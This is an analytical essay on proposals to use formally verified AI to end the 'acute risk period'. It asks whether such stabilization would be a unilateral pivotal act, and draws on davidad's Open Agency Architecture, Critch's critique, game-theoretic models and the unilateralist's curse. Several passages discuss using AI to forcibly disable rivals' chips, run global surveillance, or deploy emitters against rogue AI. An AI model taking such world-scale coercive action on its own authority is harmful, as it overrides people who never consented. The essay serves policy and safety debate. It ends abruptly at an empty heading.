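# Would Stabilizing the World with Verified AI Be a Unilateral Pivotal Act?

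## Verified AI and the plan to use it for stabilization

Verified AI, also known as guaranteed-safe AI, is artificial intelligence that its developers deploy only with a checkable proof that it meets a written safety specification, given a formal description of the world around it. Researchers have proposed it for self-driving cars, medical devices and power grids. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes online as "davidad", proposed a much larger use called a stabilization system, in which a verified AI would protect the world from uncontrolled AI until the most dangerous years have passed. His proposal is political as well as technical because the system would affect people who had no part in building it.

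### The three parts of a verified system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides the general framework, which divides a verified system into three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally states, in the terms of that model, which outcomes to avoid and the maximum probability allowed for them. The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether an AI meets the specification.

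One of the paper's examples is a service that synthesizes DNA to order. In this example, the world model covers how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the AI has to show that the risk from a given order stays below a set bound.

A world model is necessary because harm happens in the world. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between an AI's inputs and outputs, for instance by showing that a tiny change to a picture does not change the label the AI gives it. The model can be incomplete, but it has to include every future effect that bears on the specification, and where possible it should err towards assuming too many possibilities. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving human behaviour open by listing a class of things each person might do.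 The verifier then has to establish safety for every one of them.

Finding such a proof may take an enormous search, which the researchers would leave to AI, but checking it is far easier. The AI supplies a proof certificate, data that a small, trusted program can use to confirm the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of this program at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the proof or the AI. The world model matters because a flawless proof about a wrong model guarantees very little. The framework also allows weaker assurances than proof, such as a risk estimate that converges on a true bound as computation grows.

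Most AI safety work relies on testing instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) argued that testing is inadequate. Evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions. A bad answer reveals a danger, but a clean result gives little confidence that the model is safe, because users will ask other questions and combine the model with other software in ways nobody tested. He wanted a guarantee that would cover an infinite family of starting conditions at once.

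He called the workflow for producing it a "gatekeeper". AI models of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and humans review every change. A potentially much more capable AI then learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and other AI models search for a proof that the policy is safe. If the checker accepts the certificate, the operators may deploy the system. If it rejects the certificate, they can use any specific failures the search found in further training.

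### An example specification

Dalrymple's thesis includes an example of what a safety specification might require:

```
E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V   Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω))
              ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) )  <  10⁻⁴
```

ω stands for one way that circumstances outside the AI's control might turn out, and Ω is the range of possibilities. v stands for a person, and ∃v means that there is at least one such person. S is a slot in the world model for whatever is in control. In the first line, the AI fills that slot and v comes to harm. In the second line, a controller that does nothing fills it under the same circumstances, and v does not come to harm (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"). E takes the average over all circumstances, counting 1 where the whole statement is true and 0 where it is false, which gives a probability. The formula therefore requires the probability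 that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing to stay below one in ten thousand.

Because this specification compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, people who would have come to harm anyway do not count against the AI, and it has no duty to rescue them. The AI also cannot offset harm to one person by saving a thousand others, because the formula has no term for the people it saves. The example does not specify the period over which the one-in-ten-thousand figure applies.

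The guarantee also depends on how someone defines "Harmed" in the modelling language. The definition would surely include death, but whoever writes it must decide whether an engineer is harmed when a stabilization system switches off her data centre. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation.

### The acute risk period and the Open Agency Architecture

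The idea of using AI to end a dangerous period is older than Dalrymple's plan. In a fundraising appeal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2017) argued that humanity should have a stable period to learn and reflect before it settles its long-run future. Reaching that stable period would first require ending the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI expected some risk-mitigating technology to end this period, most likely one that a project would develop with the help of advanced AI.

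The term "acute risk period" is used in different ways. LessWrong's short wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* includes nuclear war among the dangers and extends the period until humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. Under that broader definition, a stabilization system would have to last a very long time.

In 2022, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, asked in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* how best to build an AI system that would help to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. His companion post *AI Neorealism* lists the dangers he had in mind. People might use AI to destroy the world or take it over permanently, or AI systems might do so on their own. AI might gradually buy up nearly all means of production, or become persuasive enough to make people adopt its goals.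 Militaries with AI might be driven to strike first. He explicitly set aside the harder aim of building an AI that shares all human values, which he thought was probably not needed for this purpose.

The architecture takes its name from engineer Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, in which separate AI systems propose plans, judge them and carry them out. davidad added formal models and proofs.

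First, AI services draft formal models of the world from data and human ideas, and people review the drafts much as programmers review code. Some services look for gaps in the current model by finding events that it allows but that would be very surprising in reality. Because nobody can put a probability on everything, the model consists of a set of probability distributions, and a plan has to be safe under the worst of them. davidad calls this approach infra-Bayesian. Meanwhile, an agenda-setting system helps the human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.

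Other AI services, the "elicitors", help stakeholders express their preferences in the model's formal language. A stakeholder is a party whose preferences count in the bargaining, directly or through a representative. Some elicitors search for futures that satisfy every preference written down so far but that people would still strongly disapprove of. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, says that most of these preferences would be prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's chance of dying, but that some would describe the large-scale change the system is supposed to bring about. The specification therefore contains the system's mission as well as its limits.

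In the next stage, planning, a learning algorithm trains inside the world model to find policies that do well under different weightings of the stakeholders' preferences, while a verified simulator supplies pessimistic scenarios. A checking algorithm then bounds how far each policy can depart from the safety requirements. AI may speed up this check but cannot affect its correctness. Finally, a bargaining solver selects a policy for which no available alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off.

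The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy by weighted majority vote, or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers. After deployment, the high-level policy delegates detailed work to many narrow policies with short time limits. Kolly and Segerie's examples of this work are writing a piece of software and operating a robot. They add that the operators could delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier stages if it malfunctioned.

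### The four hypotheses

davidad thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true:

- Scientific Sufficiency: it is feasible to build a world model that human experts fully understand and that is accurate enough, about enough of the world, to end the acute risk period.
- Deontic Sufficiency: there is a humanly understandable set of warning features such that keeping all of them near zero makes humanity's survival very likely, and such that known science allows a system to do this.
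- Model-Checking Feasibility: AI can learn policies whose performance and safety a verified algorithm can bound with high confidence, soon enough for a coalition able to carry out the plan to gain by switching to it.
- Time-Bounded Optimization: developers can put time limits on an AI's task so that it performs well without locking in its results.

The evidence for these hypotheses is uneven. For Deontic Sufficiency, Kolly and Segerie cite Dalrymple's analogy that one can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The analogy is fair for a single, well-understood danger, but a system that reshapes the world would face many dangers at once. Kolly and Segerie also warn that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

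Model checking has a better record. The best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, though checks on AI agents that act over time still worked only in simple environments. AI progress has since helped. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he now expected that many of the abilities needed for the gatekeeper workflow would arrive soon without a dedicated research team.

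The world model is harder to be confident about. Dalrymple believed that building it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation found that very implausible and doubted that the approach could produce even a provably safe robot factory. Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis failed, the failure would show before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing if the model is too poor to support any proof, but less so if the model supports a proof and is wrong in a way no reviewer has noticed.

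### The scale of the intervention

Dalrymple's words show that he had a world-scale intervention in mind. A footnote to the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis describes a fixed period after deployment when the system would be building "planetary-scale infrastructure". During those years, the warning features would register only the effects of the system's own actions, much as the later formula compares the AI with a controller that does nothing. In the comments, he wrote that he would prefer AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but he feared that such work would come too late unless someone also had a plan to build "an anti-AGI defensive TAI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, and TAI is transformative AI, which is powerful enough to change all of society. He did not say what the infrastructure would be, or whether "defensive" meant shielding people from hostile AI or preventing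 others from building it.

Kolly and Segerie describe the plan more bluntly, as one that "takes drastic measures to prevent future problems". They say the agenda-setting system helps stakeholders choose a "pivotal process", such as nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot. In AI safety, a pivotal process usually means many actions by many people and institutions that together move the world off a dangerous path, while a pivotal act does so in one large action. Nanobots everywhere look more like a pivotal act. In a later review of the post, one of the two still thought this was the only plan that could produce an AI capable of "a true pivotal act".

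Despite its wide reach, the system was meant to have a narrow purpose. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple wrote that it should aim to avoid catastrophe, and perhaps do a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and so "buy humanity some time". He did not propose that humanity defer to it forever.

In February 2024 Dalrymple published his ARIA thesis, renaming the proposal Safeguarded AI. In March he added a note to the original post saying that the draft was largely outdated, though he still considered the new version an open agency architecture. The work continued as ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, whose first demonstrations were to be in fields such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. He kept the larger ambition as the programme's "most aspirational theory of change", in which verified systems would defend humanity against rogue AI well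 enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in less than fifteen years.

The programme, which has £59 million in backing according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, has since changed course. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's new director, Ammann, turned to strengthening society's defences after timely international agreement on the gatekeeper workflow had come to look less likely.

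If one group ended the acute risk period by force and on its own authority, the people it overrode could object that nobody had asked them. Dalrymple's original plan would instead subject the builders to a checkable proof, a negotiated specification and a vote. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the power to make them or the good results of doing so. ARIA's change of course does not settle whether stabilizing the world by proof and bargaining confers that right or only makes the exercise of power safer.

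## What makes an act pivotal, and what makes it unilateral

An act is pivotal if it greatly changes the world, and unilateral if it is done without others' agreement. Debates about AI safety often conflate the two, partly because the best-known example of a pivotal act is an attack on everyone else's computers. A stabilization system would have to be pivotal to do its job, but that doesn't determine whether it would be unilateral.

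### How researchers define a pivotal act

The definition comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material. Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they reserved it for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely.

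The entry calls this a "guarded" term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. For example, someone seeking a grant to study robotic trucks might argue that unemployed truckers slow the economy, that a slow economy makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Almost anything would count as pivotal under that reasoning.

To show how large an effect must be to count as pivotal, the entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. The entry lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that fall short, because neither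 resolves the alignment problem. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

A system that prevented hostile superintelligences from arising could qualify as pivotal even if it worked only for a time. The entry lists such a system as an example and describes the temporary version as preferable. Dalrymple's hope of giving humanity some time therefore fits the definition, provided that people use the time well.

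The definition covers only an act's results, so a pivotal act requires neither force nor a lone actor. In another of the entry's examples, an AI builds a device that scans human brains, and its operators run scans of fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher could do a century of work on AI alignment in under four days. They might still fail, but humanity's chances would be very different, even if all fifty were volunteers who imposed nothing on anyone.

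According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context rather than from its definition, and its use spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The best-known example, "burn all GPUs" (the graphics processors that developers use to train AI), comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He was not recommending this, but meant it as a slight overestimate of the power that a pivotal act would require. He also argued that nobody had found a "pivotal weak act", something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later.

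### Critch's case against planning such acts

Other people did recommend something similar. Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first laboratory with AGI to shut down all the others by force. Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out their argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
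2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware, for instance with drones that carry small electromagnetic-pulse charges.

Critch agreed with the first premise. He also agreed with the second, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The change matters because the original wording implies that only the laboratory can stop anyone.

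He rejected the conclusion because a group with AGI does not have to do the stopping itself. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

Critch used "forcibly" to cover any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, whether or not it is violent. Examples include hacking a competitor, destroying its hardware, and using AI to generate a mass media campaign that gets the competitor shut down by legal means.

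He also argued that the intention does damage before anyone acts on it. A laboratory that plans to attack its rivals has to hire people who will accept an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions become unwilling to work with it, and as the team grows its members begin to distrust one another. If the laboratory obtains a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Rivals who learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, will fear for their property and physical safety, and will take more risks to obtain the technology first.

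A safety proof would relieve only some of these fears. It could show a rival that the system would not get out of control, but if the specification allowed the system to disable the rival's data centres, the proof would not rule that out.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or "an irresponsible nation" is developing one unsafely. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build these weapons themselves. An irresponsible nation would presumably not agree to the destruction of its hardware, so Critch's position allows force against a party that has refused, though he wanted a wider group behind the decision.

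A change Critch made to the post also suggests this. He had originally written of "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a reader complained that "legitimate" blurs several claims together. Critch agreed and replaced the phrase with efforts "from a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording describes the people who take part in the regulation, but not necessarily the people it restrains.

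The main objection to Critch was that regulation might never come. One commenter wrote that supporters of pivotal acts are more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not committing a fallacy, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, was similarly pessimistic, doubting that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. That would leave only extreme measures such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI. Critch is right that his opponents' conclusion does not follow from their premises, but if Byrnes is also right, the alternative Critch preferred may not be available.

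### The AI immune system

In June 2022, two months after his first post, Critch described that alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safer path, however it comes about. In a pivotal act, a single person, institution or AI system brings about the whole change, while in a pivotal process many people and institutions each bring about part of it.

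His example was an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure. It would also include a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic-pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions.

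Critch argued only that the distributed route is less dangerous, because it changes the world piece by piece, and more practical, because it does not constantly alarm everyone else. He set aside whether the immune system would make the world safe, and he did not predict that humanity would manage the distributed route.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He asked Critch what "way more secure" meant and how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer. He also asked what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring, whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal only sounds less scary.

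"Dictatorship" overstates what Critch proposed, since each state could run its own emitters under its own laws. Countries that refuse are a harder problem, because rogue AI can run there. The network's operators must then either accept the gap or act inside those countries without their consent. Dividing the work among more institutions does not remove that choice. An engineer commenting as anonymousaisafety asked whether a system in the United States would fire a missile into another country if the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

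The engineer also sketched a possible detection system, in which a cluster of computers would inspect network traffic and send encrypted alerts to an isolated supervisor. People would review each alert before anything fired. Even if the system resisted hackers, it could still make mistakes, because nobody had specified what behaviour marks an AI as rogue.

Another commenter saw no good setting for the detector. An imprecise detector would shut down nearly every computer if it were quick to fire and miss the rogue AI if it were slow to fire. A precise one would need regular updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and every update would give attackers a way in. Without updates, its designers would have to get a very difficult task right the first time. The immune system's errors would endanger people who had nothing to do with rogue AI. Citizens of a participating country might accept that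 risk through their government, but people elsewhere would have had no say in it.

### Bensinger, Kulveit and the case for discussing acts

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. If there is a 10% chance that humanity needs a pivotal act, he wrote, a stigma against the subject would give up on humanity's future in that tenth of cases. People would still rush into an act at the last minute, but without years of open discussion beforehand. He also worried that a plan with many steps and participants would hide the part its success depends on, making flaws harder to see, and that design by committee would slow down a project with little time to spare.

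Bensinger distinguished two meanings of "safer". An action can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on testing reduced the harm that tests might cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may become less likely to cause harm itself while the world stays in danger. Dalrymple's example specification has the same limitation, because it counts the harm an AI causes but not the harm it fails to prevent.

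Bensinger preferred a much gentler pivotal act than burning GPUs. A project would use AGI to copy its best thinkers as software, run thousands of fast copies, track AGI development around the world and "locally intervene" before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy far less property but involve no more agreement, because the developers it targeted would not have agreed to the surveillance or the intervention.

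Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that talk of pivotal acts leads people to consider only sudden, dramatic moves. He understood the definition to exclude gradual improvements, such as a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. He traced the disagreement to the assumptions that history changes abruptly, which leads people to look for sudden solutions, and that catastrophe is almost certain, which makes them more willing to gamble.

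The assumption about sharp turns also matters for Critch's plan, which relied on demonstrations of weaker systems to persuade outsiders in time. *Continuity assumptions* describes a "discrete world" in which powerful systems differ so much from weak ones that trends and alignment techniques do not carry over, and there are "no fire alarms". In such a world, the demonstrations might look harmless until it was too late.

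Bensinger denied having a general belief in sudden change. He argued that AGI is an invention, and that an invention goes from not working to working. He also saw a pivotal act more as a specific solution to a specific problem than as a gamble.

Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be pivotal processes. He proposed that each side publicly treat the other's approach as worth considering. But they disagreed about which approach would work, and either approach could go ahead without the agreement of the people it restrained.

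### Six properties and four cases

An act is unilateral if one actor or bloc does it on its own authority, without the agreement of others it binds or puts at risk. Whether an act is unilateral therefore depends on consent. People in the debate confuse consent with five other properties: the size of the effect, the number of actors, the use of force, secrecy and reversibility. Four hypothetical cases help separate consent from these properties.

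| | One laboratory disables its rivals' chips | Three allied states do the same | A treaty body disables a non-member's chips | A laboratory releases free verified software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Pivotal if rivals cannot soon rebuild | Pivotal if rivals cannot soon rebuild | Pivotal if no other dangerous project remains | Pivotal if it closes a main route to catastrophe |
| Number of actors | One | Three | Perhaps more than a hundred | One, then everyone who installs it |
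| Consent | None from rivals | None outside the alliance | From members only | From everyone who installs it |
| Force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secrecy | Probably high | Probably high | Rules public, timing perhaps secret | None |
| Reversibility | Owners can replace chips, but not lost time | Owners can replace chips, but not lost time | Owners can replace chips, but not lost time | Users can remove it, but nobody can recall every copy |
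| Unilateral? | Yes | Yes, towards outsiders | Yes, towards the non-member | No, unless it endangers others |

The laboratory's attack combines a large effect with force, secrecy and a lack of consent. This combination makes it a memorable example of a pivotal act but a poor basis for judging the other cases.

Three allied states could split the same attack between them, with one building the emitters, another running the detection network and the third choosing the targets. This resembles Critch's pivotal process, in which several states each carry out part of the change. A fourth state that lost its data centres would have no reason to care how many governments had shared the work. The number still matters, because three governments can check one another's judgement and each may answer to voters and courts. This is reason to expect a better decision, but it does not mean the fourth state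 has agreed to the attack.

The treaty body, even with 150 members, would also be acting unilaterally towards a non-member, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If the body had published its rules, heard objections and allowed appeals, it would have a far better claim to act than a laboratory has, but it would still lack the non-member's consent.

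The non-member may be acting unilaterally too, since an AI project that could cause a global catastrophe puts everyone at risk without their agreement. The treaty body's action can therefore be unilateral without being wrong, but the body needs a justification other than consent, such as self-defence, and good evidence that the danger is real.

The software release shows that an act can be pivotal without being unilateral. Suppose a laboratory publishes an operating system with a checkable proof that intruders cannot take it over. Nearly everyone installs it, which closes the route by which a rogue AI would have spread. The release is pivotal because it changes the world's prospects, but it is not unilateral because the laboratory forces nobody to do anything.

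This example has two weaknesses. Secure software does not stop the owner of a computer from building dangerous AI on it, so releasing the software might not be pivotal. The release could also endanger people who never installed it, for instance if it included a tool for finding security flaws, which attackers could use against older systems. Arbital's fifty volunteers are a clearer example. If they discovered how to align AI and published the method for anyone to use, they would have changed humanity's chances without binding anyone.

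Openness and reversibility can make an act less objectionable without making it consensual. Dalrymple published his plan, which allows people to criticize it but not to veto it. Likewise, a laboratory that switched off a rival's data centre for an hour would override the rival's decision to keep it running, even if the shutdown damaged nothing.

Reversibility matters more for limiting mistakes. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said that he did not consider any of the alignment problems impossible for people with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But the first critical attempt has to work, which is a good reason to want a proof before deployment. Deleting the high-level policy of Dalrymple's system would not undo what it had already built or destroyed.

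### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone is also risky because one actor's judgement may be wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everyone. The act happens even if only the most optimistic of them decides in favour, so it happens too often.

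Suppose five actors could each carry out a harmful act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one acts. With ten actors, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 65%, even though each actor's chance of error is still 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that each actor become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. Actors can also decide together. If all five had to agree, the harmful act would go ahead only once in 100,000 times. But requiring unanimity can also block good acts. If the act were good and each actor had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

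A simple majority rarely errs in either situation, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong, which has a probability of about 0.9%. This is an advantage of the vote in davidad's plan, but it depends on how the plan weights the votes. If one stakeholder held more than half the weight, the chance of error would return to that stakeholder's 10%. A majority vote also improves the decision without securing the consent of those who are outvoted.

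With a shared proof, actors would no longer have to guess whether a stabilization system meets its specification within the world model. They could still misjudge whether the model fits reality, whether the specification rules out the right harms, how other countries would respond, and whether the world would be safer without the system.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proof reduced each actor's chance of error from 10% to 6%. The chance that at least one of the five wrongly deployed the system would fall from 41% to about 27%. But if the developers published the system along with the proof, more actors could deploy it. With ten actors, each with a 6% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrongful deployment would be about 46%, higher than the original 41%.

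Sharing a proof also makes the remaining errors less independent. If five actors each had an independent 6% chance of error, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. If they all relied on the same world model, and the whole 6% came from flaws in that model, they would all be wrong 6% of the time, and adding more voters would not reduce that.

davidad's plan has a partial answer to this. In a statement on governance that Kolly and Segerie published with their explanation, he said the architecture would gather differing world models from the stakeholders, as well as independent goals. That would keep some errors independent, as long as the stakeholders did not all use the same AI to draft their models.

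### How the plan's expositors classify it

In their 2023 explanation, Kolly and Segerie wrote of a "pivotal process" and compared the architecture to an international organization rather than a single agent. The later review used the term "true pivotal act" and added that people could carry it out in "a somewhat ethical/democratic way" compared with other pivotal acts.

The preparation looks like a process because many people would write the world model, negotiate the specification and vote on deployment. Once they deployed the system, a single high-level policy would direct the work. Critch counted a single AI system as a single actor, so by his definition deployment would be a pivotal act even if every person on Earth had voted for it, though it would not then be unilateral.

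Whether the plan would be unilateral depends on how many people agree to it. davidad acknowledged that the architecture alone does not settle this, since anyone imposing it would also have to say who gets strong bargaining power. He suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. The later review called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than the reviewer had thought, and predicted that the plan would probably not happen in time. A coalition short of time would be tempted to go ahead with fewer members, and everyone it left out would be subject to a system they had not agreed to.

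## The claim that every party would gain by agreeing

One reason to think the plan would not be unilateral is that rivals might join it willingly. Dalrymple expected governments and AI companies to join because he thought each would do better under a verified system than in a race to build the most powerful AI.

### The Pareto criterion

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. In a strong Pareto improvement, every party gains. Dalrymple used the strong version as his test of a good AI strategy, but in the 2022 post he claimed the improvement only for an "implementation-adequate coalition". He meant roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers whose choices about AI matter strategically.

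Suppose there are five AI powers, with weights of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. The largest two hold 65% of the total weight, so a plan that benefited only those two could pass the test. The other three powers and every country without an AI industry might be worse off.

Dalrymple also measured gains by what the decision-makers would want if they were as well informed as they realistically could be. Real governments may reject a plan that would benefit them. According to *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, to reach Pareto-improving agreements, coalitions need members who understand cause and effect, know their own interests and can bargain efficiently.

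His roadmap, which Kolly and Segerie published with their explanation, started with the strongest parties. AI laboratories would agree by 2028 to invest more in the architecture, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. Kolly and Segerie thought the major laboratories would also have to stop building larger models for at least a year, so joining would require a sacrifice.

### A game with two players

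Dalrymple included a simple game in an appendix to ARIA's first thesis to show why rivals might accept that sacrifice. Two players with equal prospects each choose once between "safe design" and "mainstream". Choosing "safe design" commits a player to using superhuman AI only inside verified systems until the acute risk period ends. A player who chooses "mainstream" develops AI without that restriction.

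The payoffs run from 0 for a catastrophic accident to 1 for winning the race with unconstrained AI that turns out to be aligned. Losing to a rival whose unconstrained AI is aligned is worth 0.1. Dalrymple put the chance of an accident at 50% for mainstream AI and 0.6% for safe design. If one player commits to safe design and its rival does not, the player who commits has a 5% chance of winning.

Safe design is safer but less profitable, because for T years the players forgo much of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that the danger has passed, and they can have all of it. Dalrymple calculated α, the fraction of the total value that they keep, as follows:

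```
α = α₀ (1 − γ^T) + γ^T
```

α₀ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that verified systems can deliver in the meantime. γ reduces the weight of each later year. Dalrymple set it at 1/1.0533, using the US interest rate of the time, 5.33%. If the process takes ten years and verified systems deliver 16.9% of the value, γ^T is about 0.595, and α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

If both players commit, each can therefore expect about 0.66, since accidents are rare. A player who defects has a 95% chance of winning, but its AI causes an accident half the time, so winning adds 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, to its expected value. In the remaining 5% of cases, the rival wins with a safe system and shares the benefits, which adds about 0.03. The defector's total is 0.51, less than the 0.66 it could expect if both players committed.

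The same formulas give a different result for a process that takes twenty years and delivers only 5% of the value in the meantime. The table shows player A's payoff in both cases.

| Choices | 10 years, 16.9% of value | 20 years, 5% of value |
|---|---|---|
| Both commit | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| A defects, B commits | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Neither commits | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| A commits, B defects | 0.08 | 0.07 |

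In the ten-year case, joint commitment is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing its choice while the other keeps its own. A race is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects its rival to defect gets 0.28 by defecting and only 0.08 by committing. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

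The twenty-year case is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would prefer joint commitment to a race, but whatever one does, the other does better by defecting, so the agreement fails. If the process took even longer, neither would want an agreement. When Dalrymple wrote the thesis, he thought people expected the process to take 30 years and deliver 3% of the value. With those figures, joint commitment is worth 0.23 to each player, less than a race is worth.

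### The thresholds of 15 years and 5%

Dalrymple concluded that a cooperative equilibrium would exist if the process took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value during that time. These are round figures. Under his formulas, a process that delivered exactly 5% could last about 14 years at most, and a 15-year process would have to deliver nearly 9%.

The agreement's stability depends much more on how long the process takes than on interim profit. The agreement would be stable for about 13 years even if verified systems delivered nothing in the meantime, and raising their share to 5% would add only a year. But the players in the game know from the start how long the process will take. Real governments would have to commit without knowing whether the researchers would finish in ten years, in thirty or at all.

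The result also depends on the political assumption that the benefits would be divided fairly equally, and the parties would have to negotiate that division. Dalrymple described safe design as "multilateralist" and assumed that when a safe system wins, the losing player still receives at least 99% of what the winner does. In the ten-year case, the agreement stops being stable if the loser's share falls below about half.

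### How dangerous the players think a race is

In his governance statement, Dalrymple acknowledged that decision-makers have to believe that even the winner of a race runs a "nontrivial" risk of existential catastrophe. He thought that many already did, and there is some evidence for this. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

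However, a nontrivial risk of an accident is not enough to make the agreement stable. In the ten-year case, it is stable only if the players put that risk above about 34%. Dalrymple used 50% because he considered it the least confident figure for an event that either happens or does not, not because he had estimated the risk.

Many people who worry about AI put the probability lower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as permanent loss of human control. The paper uses 15% in its own model. At 15%, a player in Dalrymple's ten-year case would get 0.84 by defecting and 0.66 by keeping the agreement.

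The 34% threshold is as high as it is partly because Dalrymple made a catastrophe only 0.1 worse than losing the race. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher derives a general rule. Let W be how much better winning is than a joint pause, and D how much worse a catastrophe is than a joint pause. If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice only when the risk of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1%. In Dalrymple's ten-year case, winning is worth 0.34 more than the agreement and a catastrophe 0.66 less, so the rule gives 34%.

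Patience also lowers the threshold. At an annual discount rate of 1%, the players in Dalrymple's analysis would need to put the risk of an accident at only about 9%. A patient government that considers extinction far worse than defeat therefore has a good reason to agree, but a government that wants results before the next election, or regards defeat by its rival as almost as bad as extinction, may not have one.

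### Trust and hidden defection

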